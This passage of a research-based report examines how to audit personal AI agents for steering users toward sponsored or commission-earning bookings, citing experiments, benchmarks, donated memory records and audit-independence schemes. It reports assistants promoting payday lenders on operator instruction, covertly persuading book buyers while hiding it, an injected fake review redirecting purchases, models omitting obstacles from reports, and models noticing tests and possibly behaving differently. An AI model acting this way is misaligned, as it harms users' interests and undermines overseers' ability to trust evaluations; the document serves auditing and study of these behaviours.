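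| What the user added | Sponsored share, ten downloadable models | Sponsored share, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

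The most effective request asked for a table and gave the model a rule for choosing based on price. The rule worked nearly as well without the table, so the table may matter less than the paper's title, *Just Ask for a Table*, suggests. The rule also suits only users who care mainly about price. Someone who would pay more for a shorter journey needs a different rule, and most users won't know they need to give one.

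The drop in the sponsored share is better established than its initial level. Three different language models graded the same replies and put the share at 47%, 65% and 71% before the request for a table, but all three put it below 2% afterward.

The reproduction also included a user in financial distress and an instruction to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials. The researchers counted any mention of a lender by name as promotion, which they estimate inflated the figures by less than 2%. They argue that comparing offers would not help such a user and that only better safety training would.

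### Sponsored labels in a marketplace

An agent can also encounter sponsorship on the sites where it shops. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Dylan Liu, 2026) tests this with a simulated booking platform and a simulated user. Liu released the benchmark in July 2026 and later rebuilt it from scratch. The figures here come from the rebuilt version.

The benchmark has 192 situations, such as booking a hotel or ordering a laptop. Each runs once as a control and again in nine variants that each change one thing. The user tells the agent to choose the cheapest option that meets her requirements. One of the six options is a decoy that meets them but costs 10–25% more than the right choice and has the highest rating. In the sponsored variant, the decoy moves to the top of the page, labeled as sponsored and as the best match.

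A run counts as a success only if the agent places the right order, or correctly places none. The agent must also share no unnecessary personal details, get permission where the user requires it, stay within its authority and report truthfully. Across 17 models with downloadable weights, success ranged from 2% for Qwen3.5-0.8B to 82% for Gemma-4-31B. A simple rule-based program reached 100%, so the tasks were solvable. The most common breach was sending a detail the service needed without first asking the user, even though she had told the agent to ask, so a low score isn't evidence of bias towards a seller.

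The sponsored label raised purchases of the decoy from 11% in the control runs to 12%. Without the control runs, an auditor might have blamed sponsorship for the whole 12%. The agents also made other mistakes in the control runs, buying something too cheap to meet the requirements in 14% of them and paying for an extra feature nobody had asked for in 9%.

Other kinds of pressure worked much better. When a fake review told AI assistants to book the decoy, decoy purchases rose from 12% to 33%. When the booking form included two extra "recommended" fields, the agent sent unnecessary personal details in 58% of runs, up from 2.4%.

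When the agent's memory held an outdated preference, the share of choices that broke the user's current requirement rose only from 19% to 21%, which could be chance. But each outdated entry had an older date than the one that replaced it, so this result may not apply to Ana's "prefers business class", which has no later entry to correct it.

### The operator's instruction or the marketplace's label

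Sponsorship had a large effect in Wu and colleagues' experiment and almost none in Dylan Liu's SovereignPA-Bench. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues put the sponsorship in the operator's instruction, which developers train models to follow. In SovereignPA-Bench, the label came from the marketplace and the agent's own instructions told it to act for the user, so it could treat the label as a seller's claim rather than as part of its task.

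Wadi and Ma tested the agent's role more directly in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (September 2026). Earlier studies had found that agents are less likely to choose an item labelled "Sponsored", according to *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026). Wadi and Ma found that this effect weakens when the system prompt says the agent works for a booking platform. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't show that agents prefer sponsors.

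The user's wording could also explain much of the difference. Dylan Liu's users asked for the cheapest option that met their requirements, while Wu and colleagues' users did not. When Maier and colleagues' users added a similar rule, the sponsored share fell to 2.4% in the downloadable models, even though the operator's instruction remained. Liu mentions the rule, the short list of visible prices and the choice of models as possible reasons for the small effect, but did not test any of them. A direct test would use the same flights and put the sponsorship either in the system prompt or on the page, with and without the user's rule.

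Marketplaces can steer agents strongly. In *CAVEAT* (2026), simulated shops promote the products they prefer with badges, sponsored places and top positions in the default ranking. They do not fake reviews, and the agent can re-sort the results. Dylan Liu reports that agents bought the best product far less often under these conditions.

Labels are also less common in practice than in these tests. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 public servers that offer tools to agents, such as product searches, and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% of them. Of the 6,499 ads they collected, only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label. Dylan Liu's result for clearly labelled products may not apply to ads without one.

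### What remains untested

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the agent's instructions themselves. A commercial product uses its vendor's system prompt, which users normally cannot see. *AISPA* (2026) points out that such a prompt can make an otherwise well-behaved model act against its users, for example by putting engagement ahead of accuracy. It also accepts that companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protection against attacks.

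Yao Liu writes that nobody can currently measure whether a particular AI travel agent in use steers people towards bookings that earn higher commissions. Testing the finished product with invented users would at least capture the effect of its hidden instructions, which are missing when researchers test the model directly. That model may also differ from the product in other ways.

The tests also cover very little time. Alex makes one request, and the inbox holds ten emails. A real agent's memory grows over months and can include its own mistaken bookings. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports that agents respond measurably to information about their users, and notes that people often don't know how much these systems store about them. An auditor could run personas for months and let the agent build its memory from its own earlier choices. She would need many copies of each persona,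 because small early differences could grow with every booking.

Finally, these personas have invented wishes, as sock puppets and Li's headphone buyers do. Alex is either rich or poor, which may exaggerate the effect of wealth. Dylan Liu's simulated users always know what they want, answer correctly and never get tired of questions. Only real travellers can say how much more they would pay, and for what. One who asks for the cheapest flight may be glad to pay $20 more to avoid leaving at five in the morning, and would not consider the more expensive booking a mistake.

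## Testing personal AI agents with real people

A real traveller has preferences that the auditor did not write, such as how much she would pay to avoid leaving at five in the morning. The auditor can also tell her who paid whom and ask her again, which brings her answer closer to a considered preference.

Language models are poor substitutes for real people in these tests. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,576 human judgements about where to place an ad in a chatbot's answer. People preferred the ad closer to the end of the answer when it was labelled as sponsored. Eight leading models judged the same pairs of answers, and their preferences differed systematically from people's. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions.

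### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 American eBook readers each choose a book they expected to receive. The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle titles, priced at $7.40 on average. Participants used either a search page or a chat assistant, which ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

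The software marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so sponsored books suited readers as well as the others on average. Without any influence, readers would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

The study compared five groups. In search placement, sponsored books appeared at the top of each results page. In chat placement, the assistant showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In chat persuasion, the assistant had a hidden instruction to push readers strongly towards the sponsored book. A fourth group faced the same persuasion but was warned beforehand and saw "Sponsored" labels. In the fifth group, the assistant also had an instruction to keep readers from noticing the persuasion.

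Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
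| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Moving from search to chat did not by itself significantly change the share of sponsored choices, but that share more than doubled when the models were instructed to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly.

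The labels had no significant effect on what people chose, but the estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from a drop of 15 percentage points to a rise of 4. The researchers also ran the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one. The labelled group's low detection score may partly reflect the question, because people who see a "Sponsored" label may not consider an openly promoted book "bias".

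The assistants promoted sponsored books partly by underselling the alternatives. In the chat persuasion group, they were 65 points more likely to link a book to the reader's own tastes if it was sponsored, and 55 points more likely to attach caveats or warnings if it was not. They also wrote 67 more words about sponsored books. Caveats about rival books were most strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book, though the researchers did not randomize these tactics.

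The assistant rarely gave plainly false praise, so an auditor who only checked its facts would find little wrong. Comparing its descriptions of sponsored books with those of other books would quickly reveal the pattern.

The experiment measures what these models can do when an operator tells them to persuade, but it provides no evidence about how many shops give that instruction. In the two groups without disclosure, the instruction also said that participants had consented to being deceived, which may have made the models more willing to comply. Participants chose one inexpensive product in a single session and paid nothing for it.

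### Keeping the book, then giving it up

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then told everyone about the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points in the chat placement group, and by 1.2 points in the search placement group, where the drop was not significant.

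Salvi and colleagues interpret the first result as a sign that people were really convinced, since those who had merely given in would readily have taken the money. The result is evidence against the idea that the assistant talked people into books they considered worthless. The assistant may have served some of them well, because the catalogue came from lists of popular books and several of the five on offer may have suited them equally well.

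But the choice compared the book with a dollar, not with the other books. Suppose the sponsored book is worth $3 to a reader and another book she passed over is worth $6. She keeps the sponsored one, and her regret is $3. She also decides just after an assistant has praised that book and played down the others, which may have raised the value she places on it.

The fall after the debriefing is better evidence of persuasion. The fall was only five points, but most participants had already taken the dollar. Among those who had kept their book, 26 of 152 (17%) in the chat persuasion group gave it up, compared with 10 of 133 (8%) in the search group. Some of those 26 readers may have valued the book at more than a dollar only until they learned about the promotion.

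Others may have resented being tricked. The group with labels had known about the sponsorship throughout, yet its share fell just as much. The chat placement group read only neutral descriptions, and its fall of 3.2 points is close enough to 5 that the difference could be chance. According to Salvi and colleagues, the debriefing presented the experiment as a study of AI-driven manipulation, which could put people off a book they would otherwise have liked. The figures include everyone in each group, and 39% of the chat persuasion group had chosen an unsponsored book. If those readers gave up their books as often as the rest, resentment would be the likelier explanation.

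Neither result shows that the assistant misunderstood anyone. It may have understood a reader's tastes very well and used them to sell her the wrong book. The definition of vendor-favouring misreading used here covers that case too, but only if the reader lost something by it. The experiment shows that persuasion benefited the vendor, moving about 34 more people in every 100 to a sponsored book than neutral chat did, but it does not show whether readers lost anything.

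An auditor could measure those losses by changing the last step. She would tell each reader plainly who sponsored what, show all the books again with their catalogue descriptions, and let the reader swap. Swapping would show regret, and keeping the book would be much better evidence that the reader had been well served than refusing $1 is.

### Why satisfied users prove little

A vendor accused of steering its users cannot rebut the charge by showing that they are happy and rarely complain. In the bookshop experiment, readers in the chat persuasion group and readers who used the neutral chat both rated their experience at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for search users. The ratings therefore did not distinguish the sponsored chat from the neutral one. Readers' confidence that the book suited them also did not differ significantly between groups.

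Complaints would have been almost as uninformative. When the assistant hid its intent, 14.6% of readers noticed bias, compared with 10.7% in the neutral chat, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the hidden persuasion had raised sponsored choices by 14 points, so an auditor can't treat a lack of complaints as a good sign. She should still follow up specific complaints, because readers who noticed something were often right about which books the assistant favoured.

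Ratings from ordinary use have a similar weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead her to act against her own values. Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up than average. Approval fell below average where users appeared to have already acted on the assistant's advice or value judgements. Ratings given before users act on advice will therefore miss any regret that follows.

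Users also cannot tell whether an agent's memory works. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) gave nine colleagues a companion agent called Lita for about a month. Because of a programming error, two of its three memory layers never combined new observations with old ones, and the store that modelled each user's habits had discarded 73.6% of its observations. The colleagues still rated Lita's recall of past conversations about two thirds of the way up the scale and its understanding of their interests at the midpoint.

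Recall was the part of Lita that worked, so the participants were right about what they could observe. They gave low marks when asked whether Lita understood them. The sample is tiny, but the reason for the gap applies widely. Ana can tell that her agent remembered her trip to Lisbon, but she can't tell that it dropped every remark she made about saving money.

### What donated chats and memories show so far

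To find errors like that, an auditor needs Ana's own records as well as her opinion. Several research teams have collected such records from ChatGPT users. ChatGPT's export file contains past conversations and, at least until early 2026, also contained a log of the memories it saved. The users volunteered their data, so these samples are subject to self-selection bias.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a collection from 300 people who requested their data under the GDPR, donated their conversations and answered a survey. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 donors from that collection and found 2,050 memory entries, only 4% of which followed a message asking ChatGPT to remember or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan,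 and also found that ChatGPT had created over 95% of entries unprompted. ChatGPT therefore writes most of the profile, which the user may never read. Both teams searched for words such as "remember", so they may have missed some indirect requests, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

Dash and colleagues also checked whether the memories matched the conversations, and report that 84% were directly grounded in what users wrote. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it measures how many of a memory's words appear anywhere in the donor's history, and a long history contains most common words. The figure was 47% when they compared each memory with only the message that triggered it. A language model that judged meaning instead of wording rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported.

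A memory can match the conversation perfectly and still be false. One donor asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The judge marked this as weakly supported, though it is probably right. It would be wrong if the donor had been choosing music for a friend's party, and only the donor could confirm that.

Other errors come from treating something temporary as permanent. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's memory turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions described a cold that the system still remembered weeks later, and they objected to personality labels based on single experiences. A recorded preference such as "Prefers business class" could easily be the same kind of mistake.

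### Asking donors to correct the profile

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) came closest to having donors check a profile. Eighteen ChatGPT users loaded their exported histories into a tool that drew conclusions about the users, who then rated 215 of those conclusions. They considered 77.2% accurate and about 16% inaccurate, and 10.2% were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. For one participant, the tool had treated a detail from a pasted job advert as a personal fact. For another, it had treated a one-off request as a habit.

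These percentages are not error rates for ChatGPT, because the researchers' own tool made the inferences and participants rated a mix of conclusions that stood out to them and ones the tool flagged as most sensitive. The study shows that people can do the task and that many want to correct what they find.

Participants were also much less comfortable with advertisers using the conclusions (2.58 out of 5) than with the AI company using them to improve conversations (3.75). They were least comfortable with apps that would act on the conclusions (2.34). An auditor should therefore ask the donor both whether each entry is true and whether an agent may use it to spend the donor's money.

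The auditor would begin by asking Ana what she wants from a flight, before she sees the stored profile and starts to agree with it. She would then export her conversations and stored memories and mark each entry as true, outdated, never true or true only in some situations. The auditor could slip in a few entries from another donor's profile to see how readily Ana accepts statements about herself.

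### Replaying the decision

Correcting the profile identifies its errors, but some of them never affect a booking. To find the ones that do, the auditor has Ana repeat an old request twice, first with the stored profile and then with the corrected one. The available flights must be the same both times, and the request must be run several times with each profile because an agent's answers vary.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, showed that chatbots' answers depend on whose account is used. They had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste fixed questions into their own accounts, including nine requests for recommendations. Tesla appeared in 93% of the lists of recommended companies when the researchers asked the underlying models directly, with no user history, but in 35% of the lists from real users' accounts. They measured how much the answers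 varied, but not whether users preferred their personalised lists.

When an auditor replays Ana's request in her own account, deleting "prefers business class" from her saved memories may leave the conversations and receipts it came from. If the agent still books business class, the auditor has to hide those too to find out which record is responsible.

Ana then sees every flight, including ones the agent never found, along with the fares and any commissions the auditor knows about. She chooses without being told which flight the agent picked. If her choice differs, the auditor asks how much cheaper the agent's flight would have to be for her to take it. If she says €70, the auditor estimates her regret at about €70. Some people won't have a settled figure, and the auditor should leave those cases out.

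### Which way the errors run

For every error, the auditor records whether it would have earned the vendor more or less than Ana's own choice. If the auditor doesn't know the commissions, she can at least count how many false entries make donors look more willing to spend and how many make them look less willing.

Even a system with no commercial bias may make more errors in one direction than the other, so an even split is the wrong benchmark. For example, people keep receipts for expensive trips but leave no record of the ones they decided were too expensive. The auditor could have a separate model, with neutral instructions and no commercial incentive, build a profile from the same conversations. Suppose 30 of the vendor's 40 false entries about spending exaggerate what donors would pay, compared with 22 of 40 in the neutral profile. That is 10 more than an even split for the vendor and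 2 more for the neutral profile, so the records would explain only about a fifth of the vendor's excess, and the vendor would have to account for the rest. Dash and colleagues have trained open models to write memories resembling ChatGPT's, so building a separate profile is technically feasible, though a model trained to imitate the vendor's would also copy its bias.

Researchers have carried out parts of this procedure separately. But nobody appears to have asked donors to correct the memories a vendor actually stored about them, replayed donors' real decisions with the full set of options, or recorded whether the errors favoured the vendor.

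This testing may also become harder. Both studies of ChatGPT's memories relied on log entries that link each memory to the message that triggered it. Zaman and Hoque describe a newer version, announced in 2026, that builds its memory in the background from many conversations at once. An entry made this way may not come from any single message, though Ana could still say whether it was true.

The number of donors needed is manageable. If unbiased errors favoured the vendor half the time and the agent's did so 60% of the time, an auditor would need about 200 errors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the agent made one error in every five replayed decisions, the auditor would need to replay 1,000 decisions, or ten from each of 100 donors. Recruiting more donors and replaying fewer decisions from each would be better, because one false memory can cause the same error in all ten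 of a person's bookings.

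## Checking that the tested agent is the one people use

Replaying 1,000 decisions with 100 donors could take months, and the vendor can change the agent during that time. When researchers test with invented users instead, they often run the bare model rather than the finished product. Either way, an auditor who does everything else right can still publish a clean result about an agent that nobody uses.

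### One name, several products

Researchers usually reach a model through its programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests directly. Ana uses an app, where the vendor adds hidden instructions, search tools, filters and memory. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it "configuration drift" when changes to this setup make an audit out of date even though the model is the same. Its examples include switching on a new tool and sending some users' requests to a different model.

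A model's answers can depend heavily on the service through which people use it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 with 100 questions on politically sensitive Chinese topics. The answers from DeepSeek's own service differed clearly from those of other companies' models, but those from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. Meta's chatbot also stood out on questions about Meta, while the Llama 4 model behind it did not. An auditor who tested only the hosted copies would have missed both differences.

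The software around a model also affects how well it performs. According to the programmer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's default software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which kept the model's earlier reasoning between requests. Testing a travel agent through an API could therefore reveal booking errors that the app would not make.

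Operators can change a model's behaviour with instructions alone. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, and that extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions. Safeguard settings also change behaviour. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested several variants of the same model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early variant with some safeguards switched off rarely refused one set of risky requests, whereas the variants with full production safeguards refused them throughout. SecureBio knew which settings it was testing because OpenAI had supplied them, but a customer who opens an app normally doesn't know which settings are in use.

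Two customers may be using different versions of the agent. Suppose a vendor tries a new default, such as showing partner hotels first, on 5% of accounts chosen at random. An auditor with 20 test accounts has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of them will have the new default. She would need 59 accounts to bring that chance below 5%. Repeating the test on one account wouldn't help, because the account would stay in the same group.

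Even outside such experiments, each agent has its own memory, and Wang and colleagues found that answers vary with the account. A new test account shows how the agent answers a user with no history.

### Thirteen months of the same audit

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how long an audit result lasts. Language models played a venture capital investor who read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed. Each run tested 216 founder profiles 25 times each, for a total of 5,400 calls. The study made 248,400 calls across three rounds of tests, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

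Founders from elite universities such as Harvard received more money than founders from less prestigious ones. The table shows the average gap for the four first-round models and for their replacements.

| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Elite gap, 2025 | Elite gap of its successor, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available, shutdown due on 14 January 2027 | €16,950 | €24,987 |
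| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Withdrawn on 14 May 2026 from the hosting service used in the audit | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

The bias toward elite founders persisted at all five providers in the study, including Anthropic, whose model was added in the second round. It appeared in all 16 runs with the original pitch. In October, Facchini tried six pitches on six models and found the bias significant in 33 of the 36 combinations.

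The size and form of the bias were less stable. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders about 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor 33 points more often. But among founders who got money, the gap in investment size between elite founders and others fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who tracked only the size of investments would have reported an improvement. A travel agent could likewise start recommending a sponsor far more often while earning less from each booking.

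GPT-4.1 was the only model that Facchini could test under the same name a year later. Although the prompts were identical to the last character, its elite gap had fallen to €12,966, and an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. The nine measured effects had changed significantly as a group, but no single change passed the strictest test, which allowed for the small number of founder names. The researchers' software had also not recorded which model answered in 2025, so identifying it depends on the saved code. The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is reasonable but not overwhelming.

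### Who decides when the evidence expires

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audited model can change. In "version drift", the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by adding a filter. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its changelog announced the switch, but the model's replies did not indicate it.

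Customers get limited warning before a model is shut down. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models but gave three for GPT-4.1. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. Mistral also promised six months' notice and gave three. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model.

Facchini argues that the provider controls when audit evidence goes out of date. A bias may be common to a whole class of models, but an audit describes one model on one date, and the company that controls the model does not have to tell the auditor when the model changes. Facchini therefore recommends testing successive models, recording which version produced each response, and repeating an audit whenever the model changes. New York City, by contrast, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

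The documents support this argument better than the measurements do. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds, and retested each model only once, in a third round five weeks after the second. Between those two rounds, the elite advantage in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although the version label stayed the same. Facchini cannot tell whether this was a lasting change or ordinary variation.

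Commercial bias may not last as long as the preference for elite universities, which probably comes from training data that many companies share. A vendor can add a sponsorship instruction on Monday and remove it on Friday. Because the vendor controls both the fault and the evidence of it, a clean result from last month is an even less reliable guide to today's agent.

### When a model recognises a test

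A system may also behave differently because it appears to be under test. Platforms already block accounts they recognise as automated, and a language model may itself detect that a situation looks artificial.

In about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's output included comments about being tested, mostly in unusual scenarios (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic said that its safety assessment still held but that the test scenarios urgently needed to be more realistic.

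GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI also reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. If the newer model recognised more of those tests, the similar scores are weaker evidence that the two models behave equally well in ordinary use.

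A model's remarks about being tested are an imperfect measure of whether it notices tests. Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might only show its awareness less often. A model can also notice a test and still act as it would otherwise.

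For an auditor of personal agents, the problem affects clean results most. If Alex's ten tidy emails look invented, an agent may be more careful with her money than with Ana's. A biased result is harder to dismiss, but it can also be misleading, because a model that takes a scenario for a role-play may follow a sponsor's instruction that it would resist with a real customer. More detailed inboxes and ordinary requests should help. Donated records help more, because they show choices the agent made while serving a customer.

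### Safeguards and their costs

The cheapest safeguard is to date every result and record what the auditor tested, including the app version, subscription plan, country, exact requests and any model version the service reports. This requires little beyond storage and careful work. OpenAI keeps a dated change log for its GPT-6 Astra system card, which it used to correct results from a wrongly configured evaluation. Independent auditors could do the same, but a record based on the vendor's version labels will miss changes the vendor makes without updating the label.

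Repeating the test without warning can catch some of those changes, and the vendor can't prepare for it. But measuring a change takes more data than measuring a bias once. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors that favour the vendor, the auditor would need about 390 errors in each round, nearly twice as many as in the single donor test. At the same error rate, that means roughly 1,950 decisions per round. She should run each round twice within a few days to learn how much the results vary on their own. Using the same requests every time makes rounds easier to compare but also makes the test easier for the vendor to recognise, so she could keep some requests fixed and vary the rest.

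An auditor can check whether test accounts get the same treatment as customers by comparing them with donated records from the same week. Suppose 20% of the hotels recommended to test accounts belong to the vendor's partners, compared with 35% of those recommended to donors. The donors may have asked for different hotels, so the auditor asks them to paste her requests into their own accounts that week. If the gap remains, the agent's memory of the donors, a company experiment or special treatment of test accounts could explain it. She can then copy the memories the agent has stored about consenting donors into new test accounts and see how much the gap shrinks. This safeguard comes closest to testing the product as people use it, but it takes up donors' time and exposes private data. Recruiting enough donors within one week is also harder than recruiting them over three months.

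Finally, the company can sign a statement of the configuration in use, listing the model version, hidden instructions, partner services, current experiments and any commission data the agent can read. Signing takes little effort, but checking the statement takes a lot of work, and the company may resist revealing its instructions and contracts. The statement should describe what was running at the time, because a component can keep its name while loading different rules. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a safety package that silently loaded only part of its rule set.

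### Grading the audit's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander also propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions and using the lowest score as the overall grade.

| Score | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor's AI tools share with the agent? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
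| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting | The vendor or its host |
| 2 | An outside firm that the vendor pays | At most a cloud service | Only someone who fabricates a record before signing it |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays | No trained component, or the auditor uses fixed, repeatable checks | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produced it |

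Suppose the vendor pays an accountancy firm, which uses a rival company's model to examine the vendor's ordinary logs. This audit scores 2, 2 and 1, for an overall grade of 1. The DSA's independence rules for mandated audits mainly address the first question.

The second question matters because many auditors now use language models to judge answers. If the agent and the auditor's model each miss a fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

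chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are unrelated, 1% of faults will be missed by both. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that gave only about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, both reviewers would miss about 5% of faults. The panel judged generated text rather than auditing agents, so the figure is only a rough guide.

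They also calculate that an internal audit using the same model family and ordinary logs would report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They based this figure on assumed values, not tests of real agents, and it ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary two of the assumptions. In their model, an internal team with unrelated tools and secure evidence (1, 3, 3) gets a lower overall grade than an audit scoring 2 on every question, but does better in the worst case. Auditors should publish all three scores because the overall grade can be misleading.

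The protocol would not by itself expose a commercial bias that all providers share, because it grades the audit without specifying what the auditor should look for. A rival's model used as a judge could have the same bias as the agent. A score of 3 on the second question offers more protection, since a short program that compares fares with an invented user's stated preferences doesn't have a language model's biases. But someone still has to decide to calculate regret. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that a high grade on a badly designed audit is worth little. Secure evidence has a similar limit, because an authentic booking log may omit the flights the agent rejected.

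### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine each AI company as a whole, with access to internal documents, staff and systems. They define four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. This costs an estimated $300,000–600,000. The second level takes at least several months and might cost $1 million or more. At this level, auditors check that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed, partly by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs.

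The third and fourth levels involve continuous oversight at several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues say that neither is feasible yet.

They also propose certificates that list the conditions behind each conclusion and lapse when those conditions change. This would directly address the problem Facchini found, provided that auditors can detect the changes. It remains unsettled which changes should cancel a certificate. If every new filter did, a frequently updated agent would rarely have a valid one, but if only a new model did, a certificate could stay valid after a sponsorship instruction was added.

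An audit of this kind could expose a bias shared by the whole industry, because auditors could inspect each company's contracts and training objectives without an unbiased competitor for comparison. As written, though, the framework might not lead auditors to look for such a bias. It covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction. An agent that pursues the wrong goal counts as unintended behaviour, but a deliberate preference for partners does not, because it is a business decision. The framework also draws its criteria partly from industry best practice, which is a poor standard if every company takes commission in the same way. Auditors would need an explicit duty to test whether the agent serves its user. They could then use the freedom over methods that Brundage and colleagues recommend to measure regret.

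### Comparing one provider with its rivals

Often nobody knows the correct answer to a request. Arbabi and Kerschbaum avoid the need for one by sending the same questions to a target model and to several models from other companies. Their software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers have similar lists. They then calculate:

deviation of a model = average distance between its answers and the other models' answers

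A statistical test checks whether the target deviates more than its rivals. A language model also scores each answer for evasiveness and slant, and the researchers compare the target's scores with the median of its rivals' scores.

DeepSeek's own service deviated on Chinese topics but not on 100 politically sensitive questions about the United States, so the deviation was not just a general quirk of the model. To check that the method responds to known changes, the researchers trained a small model on varying proportions of DeepSeek's answers and found that the small model deviated more as the proportion increased.

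An auditor could use the same approach to find one travel agent that recommends its partner much more often than its rivals do. But the method, by design, misses anything the agents have in common. Suppose three of four agents pick flights that cost €40 more than the user's best option, and the fourth picks the best one. Each biased agent's fare differs from the other three by an average of €13, while the honest agent's differs by €40, so the auditor would flag the honest agent. Scoring each choice for commercial slant would avoid that mistake, because the honest agent would score below the median, but it still wouldn't flag the other three.

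A more promising method is to compare a copy of the model hosted by its developer with a copy hosted by another company. This can reveal what the developer's service adds, even if every rival has the same bias. But the method requires a model that other companies can host, and the auditor has to rule out harmless differences in settings as the cause of any mismatch.

Facchini found that all five providers' models favoured founders from elite universities. The audit changed the founder's university and compared each model's decisions about otherwise identical founders. A comparison between companies could easily have made this preference look normal, because all the models shared it.

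## Which method would detect which misreading: a worked audit

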